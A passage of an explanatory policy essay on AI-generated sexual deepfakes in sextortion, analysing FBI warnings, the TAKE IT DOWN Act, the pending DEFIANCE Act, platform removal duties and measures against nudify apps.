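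*Attorney General Moody Warns About How AI Can Be Used*, issued by the Florida Attorney General's Office in September 2023, makes the loosest use of the FBI's warning. Like some of the news coverage, it credits the FBI with observing an uptick in sextortion reports generally. It doesn't name the June announcement, so the claim may come from another FBI statement. The only number it attributes to the FBI, 7,000 reports, covers sextortion of minors by any method. The alert also describes a different use of AI, in an older scheme where criminals send teenagers stolen or AI-generated sexual images to win their trust and get real pictures back. It repeats NCMEC's reassurance that the blackmailer is to blame, which the FBI left out.

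The announcement is reasonable evidence of the scheme's existence and of offenders' demands. It doesn't show how fast sextortion is growing, and none of these publications includes that caveat.

### The gap in federal law

In June 2023, federal law already covered extortion and CSAM, as the announcement's footnote indicates. Posting a sexual deepfake of an adult without demanding anything was mostly a matter for the states. A 2022 federal law let people sue over real intimate images, but not fabricated ones. By the time Congress acted in 2025, many states had banned the distribution of explicit deepfakes or real intimate images, according to Fortune (2025). Others had not, and Ohio still had no law specifically on deepfakes in September 2026.

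The FBI's March 2024 notice said that AI-made CSAM is illegal, which is now slightly too broad. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that a federal appeals panel ruled in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects possessing such material at home if it depicts no real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing it. The ruling doesn't help sextortion offenders, because their fakes are useful only if they show a real person.

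People who want more than advice disagree about whom the law should target. Some want to punish offenders or let victims sue them, some want platforms to remove images quickly, and others want to act against the apps that make the fakes. The hardest case for all three approaches is an offender abroad who sends a fake privately, makes a demand and never publishes anything. The FBI didn't say where the offenders were, but its announcement links to a joint police warning about a global sextortion crisis and describes fakes sent directly to victims.

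### Punishing offenders

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* made it a U.S. federal crime to publish or threaten to publish intimate images of people without their consent. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The Act defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made with AI or any other technology, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. The definition covers pictures edited by hand, but not obvious fakes.

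The Act may also miss the most common kind of fabricated image in Thorn and NCMEC's study, an unedited nude of someone else that the offender threatens to pass off as the victim. The Act requires the identifiable person to appear in the image at least in part, and the victim doesn't appear in these images. The older extortion law has no such requirement.

If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended or caused psychological, financial, reputational or other harm. The image must not be a matter of public concern or show something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. If the person is under 18, prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone sexually. Congress excluded images that already count as child pornography, which carry much longer sentences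 under other laws. The provision on minors therefore matters mainly for fakes that show nudity but no sexually explicit conduct.

The maximum prison terms are as follows.

| Offence | Adult victim | Victim under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real or fabricated image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a fabricated image | 18 months | 30 months |

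The threat offence requires a purpose of intimidation, coercion, extortion or causing mental distress. The offender doesn't have to publish anything, so on paper it covers the private threat that the FBI described. But it adds little when the offender makes a demand. If the victim is an adult, existing extortion law already allows a sentence six months longer than the new offence does, and demanding a real sexual image from a child carries a far heavier penalty. The Act's main contribution is to cover fakes posted out of spite and threats made only to frighten someone.

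The Act also doesn't define "publish", which leaves some doubt about what counts as a threat to do so. Sextortion offenders often threaten to send the image to a few relatives or friends. In defamation law, telling one other person counts as publication, and courts may read the Act the same way. If they don't, the Act may not cover a threat to send the image to the victim's mother.

The Act requires courts to order offenders to pay restitution, but only for publishing an image. A victim who paid to stop an offender from publishing would have to rely on other laws to recover the money.

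The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who harassed people he knew. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio. Cole reports that local police charged him with misdemeanors in January and April 2025, but he kept harassing his victims. More women came forward that June, and the police gave the case to the FBI. In September 2026 a federal court sentenced him to 15 years.

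The Act probably accounts for only a small part of that sentence, because its maximums are low and Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. Investigators had an unusual advantage in his case because the victims included his former partners. Wyss and colleagues argue that a stranger overseas who sends one message from one account leaves much less evidence. American police would also need another country's help to make an arrest. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) cites experts who warn that even cases like Strahler's are increasingly difficult to prosecute.

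### Making platforms remove images

According to the Congressional Research Service, one of the Act's two main changes to federal law is a removal duty for platforms, which the FTC enforces. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal.

A request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that it is nonconsensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. An altered version of the same fake would need a new request.

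The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host material from users, and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate imagery. Congress excluded email, internet access providers and sites that mostly choose their own content. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* reports that the FTC lists messaging services among the platforms that may be covered.

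When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them. It had already written to 15 major companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the law. Each violation can cost a company up to $53,088. In September the agency was still encouraging victims to report platforms in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

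Critics of the removal duty fear that platforms will take down lawful material. A February 2025 article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the bill would lead to censorship. The Act's incentives support this concern. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but it is safe from legal claims over removing a lawful image if it acted in good faith and the unlawful publication seemed apparent. The Act also sets no penalty for a false request, and with 48 hours to decide, a cautious company may remove almost anything that someone reports.

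The removal duty is also broader than the crime. The exceptions for matters of public concern and for voluntary public exposure apply to the criminal offences against adults but not to removal requests. A politician could therefore demand the removal of a newsworthy picture that would be legal to publish.

Supporters of the Act stress what victims gain. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said it would give the public, especially children, "recourse against digital exploitation and extortion". Fast removal matters to victims because people can copy a fake for as long as it stays up. Supporters can also point out that a removal request must be signed and identify a particular image, and that the FTC can penalize only platforms that fail to "reasonably comply".

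The critics are probably right that platforms will remove some lawful images. It will be hard to learn how many, because the FTC's website collects complaints about images that platforms left up, not ones they took down.

Neither side's argument has much bearing on the private threat. If the offender never publishes the fake, the platform has nothing to remove. If the offender sends it to the victim's relatives, they have seen it long before the 48 hours are over, and the victim may be unable to tell the platform where the message is. The duty weakens a threat to post a fake publicly on a large platform, since the victim can now expect it to come down fairly quickly. The strict default privacy settings that Wolbers and colleagues recommend might do more about private threats, but the Act doesn't require them.

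### Letting victims sue

The DEFIANCE Act would let people shown in explicit deepfakes sue in federal court. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by late November. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. If the House doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends, it will have to be reintroduced and the Senate will have to pass it again.

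According to Semblen, a site that tracks politicians' positions, the DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837) would let victims sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a fake explicit image of them without consent, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could use a pseudonym and would have ten years to sue after discovering the image, or until they turn 28 if that is later. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defense.

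Some digital rights groups prefer this approach because it targets the people responsible and gives platforms no new reason to delete other people's posts. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* argues that the bill's narrow wording protects online speech from censorship and links to an endorsement from the Center for Democracy and Technology.

Since the bill covers making a fake, it would apply even if the offender never published it, so it fits the FBI's scenario better than the removal duty does. But the victim would first have to identify the offender, and a judgment for $150,000 is worth little against someone overseas whose assets an American court can't reach. The bill would be far more useful against a classmate, a colleague or a former partner.

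### Acting against the apps

A different approach is to make the fakes harder to produce. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, drew on more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind AI-made intimate images. They found 11 categories with five roles:

- **Creation:** training datasets, AI models, and the apps and websites that let people use them.
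- **Distribution:** the channels where people share the images.
- **Discovery:** online communities of deepfake makers, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- **Infrastructure:** platforms for software developers and other critical service providers.
- **Monetization:** payment processors.

Ding and colleagues argue that efforts against a single app or website often fail because another soon replaces it. In February 2018, for example, Reddit banned a deepfake forum with over 90,000 subscribers, and many members moved to a dedicated site. The map also shows that the removal duty is narrow, since it mainly concerns distribution. Several state laws criminalize creating such images without making clear whether the "creator" is the user, the app or the company that built the model.

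The services that support the apps may be easier to pressure than the apps themselves. An app's owners can change its name overnight, but they still need customers to find and pay for it. The National Association of Attorneys General has written to search engines and payment processors about this. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a Thorn study in which a small number of American teenagers reported making fake nudes of their peers with tools they found through app stores, social media or web searches. Removing the apps from stores and search results might have made a difference for those teenagers.

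The FTC has tried to use the Take It Down Act against "nudify" tools themselves, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. In May 2026 it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer these tools, treating their services as platforms that must accept removal requests. This approach is indirect, because a company could comply by adding a request form and honoring it while continuing to sell the tool. The form also wouldn't affect images that customers had already saved.

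Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology itself. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agrees with the company about the law but thinks people should shun the apps. He calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad", meaning it would restrict a great deal of lawful expression along with the abuse. A law limited to services built or advertised for undressing people without consent might survive, but it would miss general-purpose image tools that users misuse in the same way.

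Developers can also change the models. Ó Ciardha and colleagues want them to remove abuse images from training data and add safeguards against generating new ones. They cite research suggesting that careful filtering makes a model harder to tamper with. But not every developer takes these steps, and older models without these protections are still available. Nobody can control how people use a model once they have downloaded it.

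Another option is to mark AI-made images so that people can recognize them. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 describes watermarking as promising but removable. It also cites an experiment with fake videos of a public figure, in which warning labels raised the share of participants who spotted the fake from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Even proof that an image is fake may not restore the victim's reputation.

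Restricting the tools is the only one of these measures that could stop an offender abroad before the victim receives a threat. Many app stores, search engines and payment companies are American, so US regulators can influence what people in other countries can find and buy. Among offenders who use AI, restrictions would do least against those who run a downloaded model on their own computers, and they would do nothing against offenders who use a stranger's nude photo instead.
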